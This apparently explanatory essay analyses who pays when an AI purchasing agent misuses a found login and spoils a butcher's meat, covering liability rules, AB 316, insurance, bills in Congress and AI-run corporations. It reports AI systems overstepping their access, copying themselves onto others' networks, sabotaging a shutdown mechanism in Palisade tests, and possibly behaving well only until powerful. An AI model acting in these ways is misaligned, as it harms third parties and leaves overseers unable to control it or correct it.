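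Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger, since a worrying test result may later be used to prove that they knew about it. A commenter in the forum debate considered this a reason to prefer no-fault liability. Ramakrishnan thinks no-fault liability would help only partly, because the same records could still support punitive damages or show that the model had caused the harm. He therefore wants governments to require safety testing in advance and let independent experts check it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that liability should mostly fill gaps until such regulation arrives. The figures support Ramakrishnan on the largest dangers, since the threat of damages does little to deter a company that cannot pay them. The case for relying on liability is much better for a $90,000 loss of meat, which most vendors can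 pay for.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance could make a company pay in advance for the full risk of an accident. If the firm with $1 million had to insure against the whole $1 billion, the premium would be at least $100,000 a year, and the firm would stop using the agent unless it was worth that much. An insurer that charged less for safer systems would give the firm a reason to take precautions. Nearly every US state requires drivers to have liability insurance, and Britain requires it of people who keep dangerous wild animals. Weil suggests federal legislation could coordinate AI liability with insurance requirements.

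A requirement to carry insurance works only if someone is willing to sell it. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the worst possible nuclear accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much the industry has to pay. Operators must now buy a fixed amount of private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Similar rules for frontier developers would guarantee victims some money, but the public would bear any loss above the limit.

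Some insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, while a narrower one leaves injury and property damage insured. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion, applying to any actual or alleged use of AI, for policies that protect company directors and professionals. In 2025, however, the specialist company Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected.

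The restaurant should therefore check its insurance policy before connecting the agent to anything. An ordinary business liability policy would probably cover accidental damage to the butcher's meat, and often a defamation claim over the false email. If the policy contains Verisk's broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay for either. Under strict liability, the restaurant would then have to pay from its own money, and if it did not have $90,000, the butcher would still bear part of the loss.

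## How is the loss divided when several companies were involved?

If the restaurant cannot pay for the spoiled meat, the butcher will seek payment from the vendor, which sold the purchasing agent without an approval step, and from the developer, which trained the model. The restaurant, vendor and developer can each blame the other two, and all three may be tempted to blame the software.

### The defense that the AI acted on its own

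A careless defendant sometimes escapes liability because a later event, called a superseding cause, helped bring about the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), gasoline from a derailed railroad car ran into a street, and a man struck a match that ignited it. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had lit the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire.

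Courts now usually ask whether the later event was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a roadside work site, where boiling enamel burned a worker. The contractor had put up only a flimsy barrier. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability because a car entering the site was the danger that a proper barrier would have reduced.

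The vendor could compare its agent to the man with the match, since the agent used the login to achieve a goal. But that man was a stranger to the railroad, while the agent is the vendor's own product. Password misuse is also the danger that an approval step would have reduced.

California now bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending itself by blaming the system's autonomy. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which the legislature passed as AB 316 and which the nonprofit LASST cites against OpenAI. The defendant may still raise any other defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that another person or entity was at fault.

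Lawmakers acted before any defendant had succeeded with this defense, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (*AB 316*, 2025), which cited Air Canada's failed argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defenses and evidence remained available.

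AB 316 creates no new liability, so the butcher must still prove carelessness or a defect, and a link to the damage.

The vendor can argue that no reasonable tester would have predicted that an agent would use the login, but it cannot argue that it owes nothing because the agent decided by itself to do so. Both arguments rely on the same surprising behavior, but the permitted one concerns what people at the vendor could have known.

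The section also affects how a jury divides the blame. If a jury could assign 40% of the fault to the agent itself, and each company paid only its own share, the butcher would be unable to recover $36,000. AB 316 still allows evidence about the fault of other persons and entities, but a court is unlikely to treat software as either.

### Dividing the $90,000

Most US states let a jury divide responsibility by percentage, a system called comparative fault. If the butcher was partly to blame, its award would shrink or, in some states, disappear. Suppose instead that the jury finds the butcher and the wholesaler did nothing wrong, and assigns 50% to the vendor for the missing approval step, 30% to the restaurant for giving the agent access to files it did not need, and 20% to the developer for training a model that readily uses other people's passwords.

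The companies can share the loss even if they are liable under different rules. In *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart* (1978), a shopping cart broke and injured a customer. The jury put 80% of the fault on the supermarket, which had been careless, and 20% on the cart's maker, which was strictly liable for a defect. The California Supreme Court held that the two companies should split the loss in those proportions.

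Under several liability, each defendant owes the butcher only its own share of the $90,000. Under joint and several liability, each defendant owes the whole amount until the butcher has received $90,000 in total. The difference affects how much the butcher can collect when one defendant cannot pay.

| | Everyone can pay | Vendor insolvent, several liability | Vendor insolvent, joint and several liability |
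|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays | $45,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Restaurant pays | $27,000 | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| Developer pays | $18,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| Butcher receives | $90,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |

The last column assumes that the court divides the vendor's unpaid $45,000 between the other two companies in proportion to their fault, which does not happen in every state. The butcher could collect all $90,000 from the restaurant, which would then claim $36,000 from the developer. This kind of claim, by a defendant that has paid more than its share, is called contribution. If the court does not redistribute the vendor's share, the restaurant can recover only $18,000 from the developer and ends up paying $72,000.

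Indemnity usually moves the whole loss from one company to another. For example, a shop that innocently sells a defective heater can often recover from the manufacturer everything it paid an injured customer. The right to indemnity can come from the general law or a contract.

Under joint and several liability, a defendant that was barely at fault can have to pay most of the damages. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman's fiancé rammed her vehicle on a theme park ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, which had to pay 86% of her damages. Florida has since largely abolished the rule. California keeps it for economic losses, which would include the butcher's meat, but not for losses such as pain and suffering.

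AI agents make the choice between the two rules more important, because a small vendor may sell a product built on a very rich developer's model. Joint and several liability would give the developer a reason to check which vendors it supplies and whether they can pay. But the developer might have to pay for the mistakes of thousands of businesses it barely knows. The argument for protecting the butcher is that it had no say in choosing any of these companies, so they should bear the risk that one of them cannot pay.

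### What the companies' contracts can change

The companies can agree among themselves who ultimately pays. Suppose everyone is solvent and the butcher collects the full $90,000 from the restaurant. The restaurant would ordinarily recover $45,000 from the vendor and $18,000 from the developer, leaving it with a cost of $27,000. But if the vendor's terms cap its liability at one year's fees, $2,400, and the cap covers contribution claims, the restaurant's cost rises to $69,600.

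The butcher never accepted those terms, so it can still collect from the vendor directly. The cap would then not help the vendor unless the contract also required the restaurant to reimburse the vendor for outsiders' claims. With such an indemnity, the restaurant would bear both its own share and the vendor's, $72,000 in total. Many courts require clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own carelessness. Even with an indemnity, the vendor would still owe the butcher if the restaurant went bankrupt.

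A restaurant that signs standard terms for a cheap subscription probably has little power to change them. A hotel chain could insist on a higher liability cap or require the vendor to carry insurance. The final division of the loss may therefore depend more on bargaining power than on the jury's percentages. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises companies throughout the AI supply chain to record who is responsible for what, because AB 316 lets each of them present evidence of the others' fault.

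### When agents delegate to other companies' agents

Suppose the purchasing agent never accesses the cold room itself. It passes the delivery to a logistics agent built by another company, which calls a storage agent from a third, and the storage agent uses the login. No person chose this combination of agents. Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that current liability rules fit such chains badly because they assume one agent with an identifiable developer.

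A manufacturer that assembles a product from other companies' parts is usually liable for the whole product, but it normally chooses the parts before selling it. Here the vendor's software chose the other agents while carrying out the task, and Srinivasan doubts that a court could easily call the vendor the assembler. A court could avoid that question by finding that the design defect was the vendor's decision to let its agent recruit other agents without limits.

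The text of AB 316 seems clear enough that the autonomy defense is unavailable to every defendant that developed, modified or used the AI alleged to have caused the harm, though Srinivasan also says it does not specify which of several companies loses the defense. The law does not specify how to divide responsibility among those companies, and without records a jury would be guessing.

Srinivasan would require a log entry at every handoff that records which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. In the butcher's case, the court would also need to know whether one agent passed the login to another and whether a human approved any step. If the purchasing agent only asked for space and the storage agent found the login itself, most of the blame would move to the storage company. If the purchasing agent supplied the login, the vendor would remain the main target.

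The volume of records can be very large. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, notes that a follow-up investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion found more than 1,200 agents using an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. All of the agents were OpenAI's, but if they had come from three companies, a court would need to sort through those messages to find out which company was responsible.

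Engineers already have some of the tools. Srinivasan points to common formats for recording agents' tool calls and to work by the US standards agency NIST on verifying agents' identities. But there is no legal duty to use them. Identifying agents matters as much as logging what they do, because even a perfect record of what "agent 47" did doesn't help a victim who cannot find out who built it.

Courts have sometimes helped victims who could not tell which defendant injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's supreme court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his. The butcher could use this reasoning if all three companies had been careless, but it would not apply to a company that had built its agent well.

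Srinivasan offers legislators three options: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, or a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the agent that started the delegation is mainly responsible. The presumption suits the butcher's case best because that developer is the easiest company to find and would have a strong reason to keep the records that could clear it.

### Operational agency

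Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to use evidence about an AI system to judge the people behind it. In their main example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and general, and nobody can sue the software. Mukherjee and Chang would not make the system a legal person. They would have courts examine three of its features as substitutes for the usual elements of fault:

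- Goal-directedness stands in for intent. The court looks at what the system's makers designed it to pursue, as shown by its training rewards, its stated objective or the examples used to adapt it.
- Predictive processing stands in for foresight. The court asks what harm the system could predict, and whether its logs contain warnings.
- Safety architecture stands in for reasonable care. The court examines the safeguards and other design choices.

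The court would then draw a graph connecting the harm to the decisions of developers, companies that adapted the model, deployers and users. In the cold room case, the graph might start with the training that made the model persistent, then add the vendor's instructions and missing approval step, and end with the restaurant's shared files. The vendor would probably bear the largest share because an approval step could have stopped the command. The graph can show that this omission contributed to the damage, but a jury would still have to decide whether the vendor's share is 50% or 70%.

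Evidence about safeguards should be the easiest to obtain, since the vendor must know whether its product had an approval step. Evidence about goals is less certain. The model's developer did not reward it for buying crates during training, and may have kept few records of how general habits such as persistence arose. The standing instructions and the employee's request would often be more informative.

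Foresight is the hardest issue. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that a developer whose training data describes a risk cannot claim ignorance of it. A large language model's training data describes almost every common risk, including that meat spoils in a warm room, so nearly any accident would count as foreseeable. They compare the developer to a drug company whose own clinical data predicted a side effect. But a drug company's staff study its clinical data, while nobody at a developer reads most of the training text. A warning logged by the agent is better evidence of foresight, provided the vendor kept it and someone could have acted on it in time.

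### Fluid agency

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), an earlier article by Mukherjee and Chang, considers cases where such tracing fails. They call an AI system's agency fluid when its behavior varies by chance, changes as it interacts with a user and adapts to new settings. Human and machine contributions can then become too entangled to separate. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if reasonable efforts to keep records don't solve this, the law should treat the two kinds of contribution as equivalent when it assigns rights and responsibility.

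When a causal inquiry cannot succeed, Mukherjee and Chang would have tort law use strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors instead. The court would first ask whether anyone could reasonably trace the damage to particular choices. If not, an enterprise scheme might make the business running the purchasing operation pay the butcher $90,000 without proof of carelessness. A sector scheme might pay the butcher from a fund to which all vendors and developers contribute. The United States already compensates vaccine injuries in a similar way, using a tax on each dose.

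Such a scheme needs much less evidence, although the butcher would still have to show that an AI agent warmed the room. Its weakness is that careful and careless companies may pay the same amount. A vendor whose records would show that it deserved 50% of the blame might prefer to keep no records and share the cost with everyone else. Requiring reasonable records would partly solve this, but only if companies that don't keep them lose access to the shared fund.

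The original cold room case does not need this approach, because a single agent's log should show how the damage happened. Fluid agency is more useful for the chain of three companies' agents, especially if one of them has vanished along with its logs.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Anyone can then run this open-weight model on their own computers and change it. The developer cannot monitor, update or withdraw these copies, or see who uses them. The company running the model holds whatever logs exist.

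A court would therefore focus on what the developer knew and did before release. It could ask whether the developer tested how the model handled passwords and told vendors about the results. Under the Restatement's rule on components, a company that supplies a sound part is generally liable for the finished product only if it played a substantial role in integrating the part. A developer that never dealt with the vendor would have a good defense unless its model was defective. The jury might then shift most of the developer's 20% to the vendor, which chose the model and decided what to build around it.

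AB 316 bars both the developer of an open-weight model and anyone who modifies it from blaming the model's autonomy, but they can still blame each other. That becomes a problem when the modifier is anonymous. Suppose an unknown person removed a model's training against using strangers' logins, and the vendor built its agent on the published result. In a state with several liability where juries can assign fault to people who are not in court, assigning 30% to the unknown person would cost the butcher $27,000. The butcher's best reply is that a vendor that uses a model from an anonymous source without testing it should also bear the unknown person's share.

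The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends barring states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. This would protect the developer of an open-weight model if a criminal removed its safeguards and used it to steal. The recommendation may not affect the butcher's claim, because the restaurant was using the agent for lawful shopping and damages that compensate a victim are not ordinarily a penalty.

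### Bills in Congress

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects conflicts over who will pay. Several bills address parts of the problem, but none had become law by early December 2026.

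Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, deals most directly with consumers' agents. Warner introduced it in July, citing the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill would require large platforms to let users delegate tasks such as shopping to outside agents. Providers of those agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), follow users' instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep auditable records in real time. Those records could supply much of the evidence that is now missing when a chain of agents is involved. But the bill does not specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should divide a loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. It also does not specify when an agent can bind its user to a contract.

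Other proposals would make it easier to hold companies liable:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.
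- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The butcher is a third party of this kind.
- The AI LEAD Act, in the version introduced in the U.S. Senate, has separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers. It also has a section on unconscionable limits on liability, which could affect contract terms like the vendor's cap.

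Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and are preparing further bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto them.

### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

Colorado has gone further than most states in dividing responsibility, but only for discrimination. Its legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI Act with a narrower law, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026. According to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law covers automated decisions about individuals in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. It sets out how to divide fault between developers and deployers when someone sues under existing discrimination law, but gives victims no new right to sue.

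Under Colorado's new AI law, a developer is liable only if the deployer used its system as intended and the system materially contributed to the violation (Morrison Foerster, 2026). This protects developers from uses they did not plan for, but it also gives them a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. The law firm Goodwin reads the law as ruling out joint and several liability (*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The bill that the Colorado General Assembly first considered did not create such liability either, but it left it in place where other law allowed it.

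Colorado's new law also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discrimination. Goodwin expects this to encourage testing, because neither company can use a contract to shift its risk to the other. The butcher cannot use the law, because changing a cold room's temperature is not a decision about a person's access to work or services. A similar rule for property damage would stop the vendor from passing its $45,000 share to the restaurant.

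The duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Could federal law override the states?

The federal government has tried for a year to limit state AI laws, but no federal statute does so yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replies that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law in these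 ways.

Only Congress can clearly do so, and its drafts differ. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. How much that duty would help the butcher depends on whether private victims could sue over a breach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June House draft with a three-year limit on state laws.

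The FRONTIER Act, from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, is narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, it would stop states from adding transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for developers related to catastrophic risks, but would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules for deployers and users. In November, Trahan's office proposed also preserving state laws that are more protective.

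Ordinary negligence law would survive both the FRONTIER Act and the White House's recommendations, which also preserve laws of general application. AB 316 is more vulnerable to a broad override because it singles out AI. California could respond that AB 316 only stops companies from claiming an exception to ordinary tort law for AI. If Congress overrode it, companies could again argue that the agent's autonomy was a superseding cause, but they would still have to explain why an agent's misuse of a password was not the very risk they should have guarded against.

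## Could the AI system itself be made to pay?

A company that blames its agent's autonomy is blaming something that nobody can sue. Software owns no money, and as Mukherjee and Chang note, only a person or an entity such as a company can be a party to a lawsuit. Legislatures could change this. People often call any such change "AI personhood", but the term covers three separate ideas:

- **Legal duties:** AI agents would have to obey laws, but would have no rights and own nothing.
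- **A legal entity:** a registered company run by AI agents would hold assets, and victims could sue it.
- **Rights:** the law would recognize some AI systems as persons because of what they are, as it does with human beings.

### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. But laws impose duties on persons, so no law currently applies to an AI agent, and a developer cannot train an agent to respect legal limits it does not have. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows or rocks to follow it.

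O'Keefe and colleagues would fill this gap by making AI agents "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. A simpler solution would be to treat an agent as having broken a law whenever a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. Rhode Island's bill on developers' liability works this way.

O'Keefe prefers real duties for AI agents, partly because agents may soon do things that no human can, such as copying themselves or dealing with hundreds of people at once. A jury would struggle to imagine a human doing the same. Another reason is that a human could not break a law written only for AI agents. This reason is weaker, because a legislature could put the duty on the deployer instead, for example by forbidding anyone to run an agent that keeps no log.

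Giving AI agents real legal duties could help the butcher's claim against the restaurant by removing the objection that software cannot commit a tort. If the purchasing agent had a duty not to damage other people's goods carelessly, its actions in the cold room could be a tort, and the restaurant might owe the $90,000 as an employer would. A court would still have to extend the employer rule to an agent that is not a person.

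Because the agent itself would pay nothing, its design would have to make it obey the law. *Law-Following AI* contrasts an agent designed this way with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that serves its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to core criminal, constitutional and basic tort law rather than demanding perfect obedience to every law. They think the case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where immunity rules often block lawsuits. Officials there might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

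A law-following purchasing agent should have left the cold room alone. But it found the login in a shared file, so it would also have had to recognize that having the login didn't mean it had permission to use it.

### Which AI did it?

A victim needs compensation when the design fails. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes letting courts take assets that AI agents control. But the courts would first have to identify which agent caused the harm.

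In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. The small models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

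Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the law would need. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human who may be held responsible for it, much as banks must identify their customers. "Thick" identity identifies an AI actor with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

The example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identity. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. Penalties therefore work only if the law draws the boundaries between actors where their goals differ.

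Thin identity is the easier idea to defend, because every liability rule needs a defendant. Arbel and colleagues argue that it is not enough, because the human may be abroad or bankrupt, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. Watching an agent's every step would also defeat the purpose of using one. They point out that when a Walmart employee commits murder, courts punish the employee as well as considering whether Walmart was at fault, because the employee can prevent the crime simply by not committing it.

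A murderer has one body, but it is much less clear what the actor is in an AI system. It could be the model, a single conversation, a team of copies or, on another view, the character the model plays. In tests by Palisade Research in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Several models resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies.

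### Funds without full personhood

The law has allowed actors without full legal status to manage funds before. Roman law denied legal personality to enslaved people, but a master could give an enslaved person a fund to manage, called a *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master was fully liable for a deal he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for other business connected with it.

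The *peculium* dealt with commerce, so it is a better model for the order of 4,000 crates than for the spoiled meat. When a slave damaged someone's property, the master could generally choose between paying and handing over the slave. Handing over a copy of the purchasing agent would not compensate the butcher, who would have no use for it.

The modern company is a closer precedent. It owns property, makes contracts and can be sued in its own name, while its shareholders normally risk only what they invested.

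### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own it, AI agents would run it, and a public register would list its owners. Like other companies, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

An ordinary company acts through people whom outsiders can identify, whereas an A-corp would act through a secure digital certificate. Whichever AI system held the main key could spend the corporation's money and sign its contracts. It could also issue limited passes to other agents, such as one to read network settings or one to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check each pass against the register before accepting an instruction.

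Anything an agent did with the certificate would count as the A-corp's act. The corporation could not argue that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the agent would not legally be a separate actor. This provides thin identity, since every certified act can be traced to a corporation and then to its owners. A pass with a spending limit could also have stopped the order for 4,000 crates.

Arbel and colleagues do not try to settle in advance which AI systems form one actor. They expect thick identity to develop by itself, in four steps:

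1. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power it runs on.
2. A-corps hold those resources, and courts can take them when the corporation harms someone.
3. The AI manager therefore shares broad powers only with agents whose goals match its own, and gives others narrow powers.
4. Corporations that choose badly waste their assets and fail, so those that survive behave like a single actor with coherent goals.

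Such a corporation would take precautions, the argument goes, because damages would leave it with less to spend on its goals.

### Would losing money deter an AI agent?

Scarce resources would make an agent behave carefully only if its goals depend on what the corporation will own later. That is plausible for a system that manages a warehouse for years. But if the restaurant's agent exists only to place today's order, it has no use for money next month.

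The corporation's human owners can also weaken the link by adding money after the agent behaves badly or withdrawing it after the agent behaves well. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that owners might withdraw everything and close the corporation, though they think owners of a successful one might let its agents spend some assets on the agents' own goals. The restaurant would have little reason to allow that.

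Competition does not necessarily reward lawful behavior either. It removes corporations that pay damages, but keeps those that harm people without getting caught. Suppose that using a stranger's login gains an A-corp $2,000, and victims trace one such act in 20. If the act causes $90,000 of damage and the corporation can pay in full, the expected cost is $4,500, so an agent protecting its assets would not use the login. If the corporation has only $10,000, the expected cost falls to $500, and the agent would use it. The same problem arises with any firm too poor to pay for the harm it causes.

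There is some evidence that language models take penalties into account. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which models respond to changing legal incentives. But responding to a penalty in a simulation is easier than noticing an unmentioned one during a task. The purchasing agent might never have considered that warming the cold room could lead to a lawsuit.

The case for thick identity is therefore speculative. Thin identity, with a register, a certificate and a named owner, would help victims even if no AI agent ever changed its behavior to avoid paying damages.

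### Objections to companies run by AI

One objection is that the proposal treats software as if it had human desires and fears. Arbel and colleagues reply that they mean only that agents behave in ways that tend to bring about certain results. Even bacteria change direction when nearby nutrients change. This answers the charge of assuming that AI systems are conscious, but it does not show that agents will respond to a distant lawsuit as reliably as bacteria respond to food.

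A more serious worry is that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that an A-corp could help it by giving it money in the meantime. Arbel and colleagues answer that a dangerous system would seek resources anyway, and that courts could see and seize assets held in a registered company. They add that a lawful way to gain resources makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have an interest in defending the legal order. But seizure works only if it happens before the system does its damage or moves the money.

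A third objection is that AI-run companies could come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will produce great wealth in any case, that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that humans would keep the vote. This reply shows that A-corps need not make inequality worse, but it gives no reason to create them, because governments can also tax human-run companies that use AI.

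Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would mainly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues rely on disclosure to prevent such crime, but they doubt that it would work if registration were voluntary, because pedestrians cannot choose which AI system hits them and money launderers prefer unregistered agents. They therefore argue that registration should eventually be compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and that businesses that fail to check an agent's certificate could share its liability.

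### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run, under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The same resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018. They argued that it was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that no existing model of legal personality fitted them. Critics also feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to avoid paying for harm caused by their own products. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission concluded that the new status was unnecessary, because existing people or organisations could and should be held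 responsible for the harm. It added that an electronic person would need its own funds to compensate victims, which would in effect cap what they could receive. Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has come closest to creating companies run by AI. On May 29, 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill that would allow "automated companies". The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that such a company could sign contracts and hold assets without human shareholders, though a human would still be responsible for its debts.

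PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports early criticism from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned against giving legal status to corporations run by non-human agents, and from an AI specialist, who called the plan "programmed impunity". The Argentine presidency, Presidencia de la Nación, replied that Harari's fears are a reason to grant legal personality, because someone cheated by an AI system is better off with assets to claim against than with no protection. That is true only if the company has assets and the victim would otherwise have no protection. A victim who could otherwise have sued a solvent owner might be worse off.

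Arbel and colleagues support Milei's basic idea but think the bill lacks the measures needed to make it work. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), they note that an automated company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents caused. But the bill created no register of agents, no digital keys and no duty to disclose the company's real owners, so a victim might not be able to tell which company to sue.

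The government then retreated. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported on August 20 that Patricia Bullrich, the ruling party's leader in the Senate, had announced changes that would rule out companies with no human involvement. A human or a legal person would have to take responsibility for the automated systems. A legal person can be another company, though, and that company may have no more money than the first. The plan was still a proposal in late September, according to iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados y genera alerta* (2026).

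### Rights, and laws against AI personhood

Neither an A-corp nor an Argentine automated company would give an AI system rights of its own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes "fictional" persons, such as companies, from natural persons. The law creates companies and can abolish them, but it recognizes human beings as persons because of what they are, and basic rights follow, including freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues find that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the question.

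They argue that this may become hard to maintain for some advanced future systems, for example if people want to marry robot companions or leave them money. Even if they are right, such rights would not solve the problem of compensation. A restaurant could hardly own an AI system that had a right to freedom from slavery, and the newly recognized person might have nothing to pay with.

Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 with a law that also covers animals and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024 by forbidding government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood for AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company managers.

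The Idaho and Utah laws may not prevent A-corps, because the legal person would be the corporation, not the AI system running it. Ohio's bill would be a much greater obstacle. Wyoming and Tennessee, by contrast, let certain organizations governed partly by software register as legal entities, although they did so for blockchain projects, not AI agents.

### What could the butcher collect?

Suppose the restaurant does its buying through an A-corp and puts $10,000 into it. The butcher would first have to show that the A-corp changed the cold room's settings. That could be difficult, because the agent used the wholesaler's login and did not have to present a certificate. Under the proposal, an act legally counts as an A-corp's only if the A-corp's certificate is attached to it. The rule suits contracts, but it works badly for torts, which an agent can commit without identifying itself. If the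 law required the wholesaler's system to check certificates, the butcher might have a claim against the wholesaler for the missing check.

If the butcher overcame this obstacle, it would recover at most $10,000 of its $90,000 from the A-corp, and less if others had claims too. If the A-corp also owed the wholesaler $120,000 for crates that had since gone bad, and the two creditors shared the money in proportion to their claims, the butcher would get about $4,300.

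The table compares what the butcher could collect under different rules, excluding any claim against the vendor or developer. It assumes that the restaurant can pay, the butcher is the A-corp's only creditor, and the court treats the agent's act as the A-corp's tort.

| Rule | Restaurant was careful | Butcher proves restaurant was careless |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is a tool | $0 | $90,000 |
| The restaurant is liable as an employer | $90,000 | $90,000 |
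| A-corp with $10,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| A-corp with $10,000 and $100,000 of liability insurance | $90,000 | $90,000 |

If the restaurant had been careful, the butcher would do better with an A-corp than under the present rule, but much better still if courts extended the employer rule. An A-corp would not protect a careless restaurant, because Arbel and colleagues would keep owners liable for their own negligence.

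The restaurant would have chosen the $10,000 or accepted the vendor's suggested default. The restaurant and the vendor would both have reason to keep the figure low, and the butcher would have no say. Arbel and colleagues set no minimum. They favor limited liability because it would encourage people to use A-corps, and they rely on courts to "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay when a corporation has too little money for its business.

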